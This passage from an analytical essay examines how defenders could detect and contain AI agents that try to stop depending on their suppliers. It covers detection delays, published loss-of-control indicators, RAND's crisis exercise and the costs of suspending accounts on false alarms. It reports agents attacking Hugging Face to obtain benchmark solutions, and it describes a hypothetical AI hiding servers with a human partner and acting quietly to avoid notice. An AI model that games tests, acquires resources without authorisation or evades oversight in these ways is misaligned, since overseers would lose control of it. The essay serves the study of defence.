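Put into the formula for the usable window, these delays give very different results. If the AI needs 60 days to free itself and suppliers need 14 days to act, a response as quick as OpenAI's in July leaves 37 days to spare. The Medicare delay leaves two days if the company learned of the incident on 1 August, and puts defenders 28 days late if it learned on the 31st:

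$$60 - 9 - 14 = 37 \qquad 60 - 44 - 14 = 2 \qquad 60 - 74 - 14 = -28$$

With Manifold's median of 70 days, defenders would be 24 days late. That figure is right only if the cloud company has to wait for a public announcement. A developer can stop an agent on its own machines as soon as it discovers the problem, and can warn suppliers privately before publishing. But a cloud company that hears nothing has no reason to look at Tomas's server.

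No one has shown that any of these agents was trying to become independent. According to The Decoder, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. The cases show how long people take to notice that an agent has done something forbidden, but nobody has yet had to detect an AI that wanted to stop depending on its suppliers. Such an AI would have more reason to hide, which suggests longer delays. However, the companies were frightened by the summer's incidents and now watch more closely, which may shorten the delays.

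METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones. The investigators would ask why the agent acted as it did, whether several copies colluded, and whether it would have gone further under other circumstances. They would need to rerun the model and study its training data. These investigations could reveal whether any agent has had a goal beyond passing its test, which the dates in the table don't show.

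### Lists of warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a warning system for loss of control in February 2026. It borrowed the method from Cold War intelligence analysts, who decided in advance which developments would point to an attack, such as a build-up of military equipment, and then watched for them. In this method, an indicator is a development to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening.

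Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to be aligned;
- manipulation, especially of vulnerable users;
- deception;
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or hiding errors;
- unauthorised resource acquisition;
- goal misgeneralisation, as with the agent that ran to the coin's old spot;
- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour after release.

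Most of these help show that an AI is acting on its own account. Only unauthorised resource acquisition deals directly with assets. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect it to show up as odd calls to outside services, unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission and attempts to move data out. A developer or a cloud company could see all of these signs. The definition also covers recruiting people by manipulating them, but a bank or someone like Tomas would be unlikely to notice any of the listed signs. None of the seven would help show that an AI had not yet acquired enough resources.

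The institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the indicators have appeared only in research or controlled tests. At Level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use, and at Level 3 the same pattern appears in several places. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5, controls no longer work and large-scale harm is occurring. In February, the institute did not say which level applied.

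The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale because it began in an evaluation, like a Level 1 finding, but hit a real company. A bigger problem is that the level rises with what people have observed. A burst of clumsy incidents would raise it even if every agent involved depended completely on its developer, while an AI that quietly won a loyal partner and moved onto computers in his garage would not. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use everywhere, and that there may then be too little time between detecting a problem and having to stop it.

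An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), explains why no such list has become standard. It found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which signs would best warn of it. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and models may behave differently when tested. Open models were another gap in detection because anyone can modify them and run them unobserved.

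The companies' safety frameworks also had no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so even a developer that noticed something on day 40 might spend days deciding whether it was serious enough to tell anyone. Somani and colleagues warned that containment might fail if an AI gained significant control over resources before anybody detected it, which is close to premise 5.

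They recommended shared criteria for detection, tracking of computing resources, protection for employees who report problems, and possibly a legal duty to report incidents. A reporting duty would have helped in the Medicare case, where the government learned of the incident 10 to 40 days after the company did, but it would not have shortened the six weeks or more that passed before the company knew.

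### Who did this?

In RAND's crisis exercise, someone takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. The attack is obvious, but participants have to recommend a response without knowing who is behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks.

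Smith and colleagues found that participants most needed to know who was responsible for the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they might want China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread. It would be very hard for a government to ask for that help if it had just mobilised against China.

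Misidentifying the attacker could use up the time in which a cutoff would still work and make suppliers in the other country less willing to cooperate. For this reason, participants wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis.

Participants also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible. These included stronger defences around critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre is useful against an AI that depends on it. But participants did not know which systems were most at risk or how to shut down only those, and they asked for estimates of the side effects of the emergency measures they wanted to take.

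The exercise may have been easier for defenders than a real case would be. After a week, the organisers told participants who was responsible, so nobody had to work it out. The exercise also began with an obvious attack, whereas an AI trying to last until it no longer depended on humans would have good reason to avoid killing anyone. If the AI acted quietly, defenders would have to notice that something had been done before they could ask who did it.

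### Acting on an alarm that may be false

Defenders who wait for proof lose time, and those who act on every alarm hurt innocent people. The cloud company with 10,000 alerts could suspend all of those accounts for a day while it asks the customers to identify themselves. Let $n_f$ be the number of false alarms and $K$ the damage from each wrongful suspension. Let $n_r$ be the number of real alerts, $r$ the chance that each of these AIs would otherwise free itself before staff got round to it, and $H$ the harm that a free AI would do. Suspending everyone is worthwhile if

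$$n_r \times r \times H > n_f \times K$$

Suppose a wrongful suspension costs 500 dollars on average and $r$ is 1 percent (both figures are invented). The false alarms then cost 5 million dollars, and the suspensions prevent about 0.095 escapes from dependence on average, so $H$ has to exceed about 53 million dollars for the suspensions to be worthwhile. If the bank adds the second check and the two checks' mistakes are unrelated, only about 10 innocent customers would lose a day. This better evidence would justify the suspensions against a much smaller threat, a free AI that did more than about 56,000 dollars of harm.

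The sum doesn't account for who is harmed by each mistake. The cloud company faces angry customers and lawsuits after a wrongful suspension, while the harm from a free AI would fall mostly on other people. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to wait too long. Frequent false alarms also do harm later, because staff who have suspended a thousand harmless customers will be slower to suspend the next one. Some wrongful suspensions would also cost far more than the average of 500 dollars, such as one that leaves a hospital without its booking system for a day.

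Defenders can limit the harm from being wrong by choosing steps that are easy to reverse. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental losses of control, such as when many AI systems interact faster than people can follow. These are automatic interruptions designed for a quick reset, like the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices collapse. He does not recommend them against an AI that is deliberately resisting, since it would adapt to a short pause.

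His distinction is hard to apply to an early alarm, when nobody yet knows which kind of incident it is. A day's suspension would do little harm if the customer was innocent. If the customer was an AI with one server and no copies, the suspension would stop it, and the company could leave the account suspended permanently. But if the AI had other servers, the suspension would warn it, just as a frozen account would. Suspending all its accounts at once would avoid this, but only someone who had already combined several companies' records could identify them.

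Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework, but he thinks a response should work even when detection is poor. He also suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than lesser ones. That is probably true, but an AI that is noticed because it has done enormous damage may have stopped depending on its suppliers long before.

Cutting the AI off is also the most direct test of whether it was still dependent, but the result is clear only if the AI comes back. If the hypothetical model is running again two days later, the defenders know that refusals no longer stop it. If a month passes without any sign of it, they can't tell whether it is gone for good or Tomas still has the disk.
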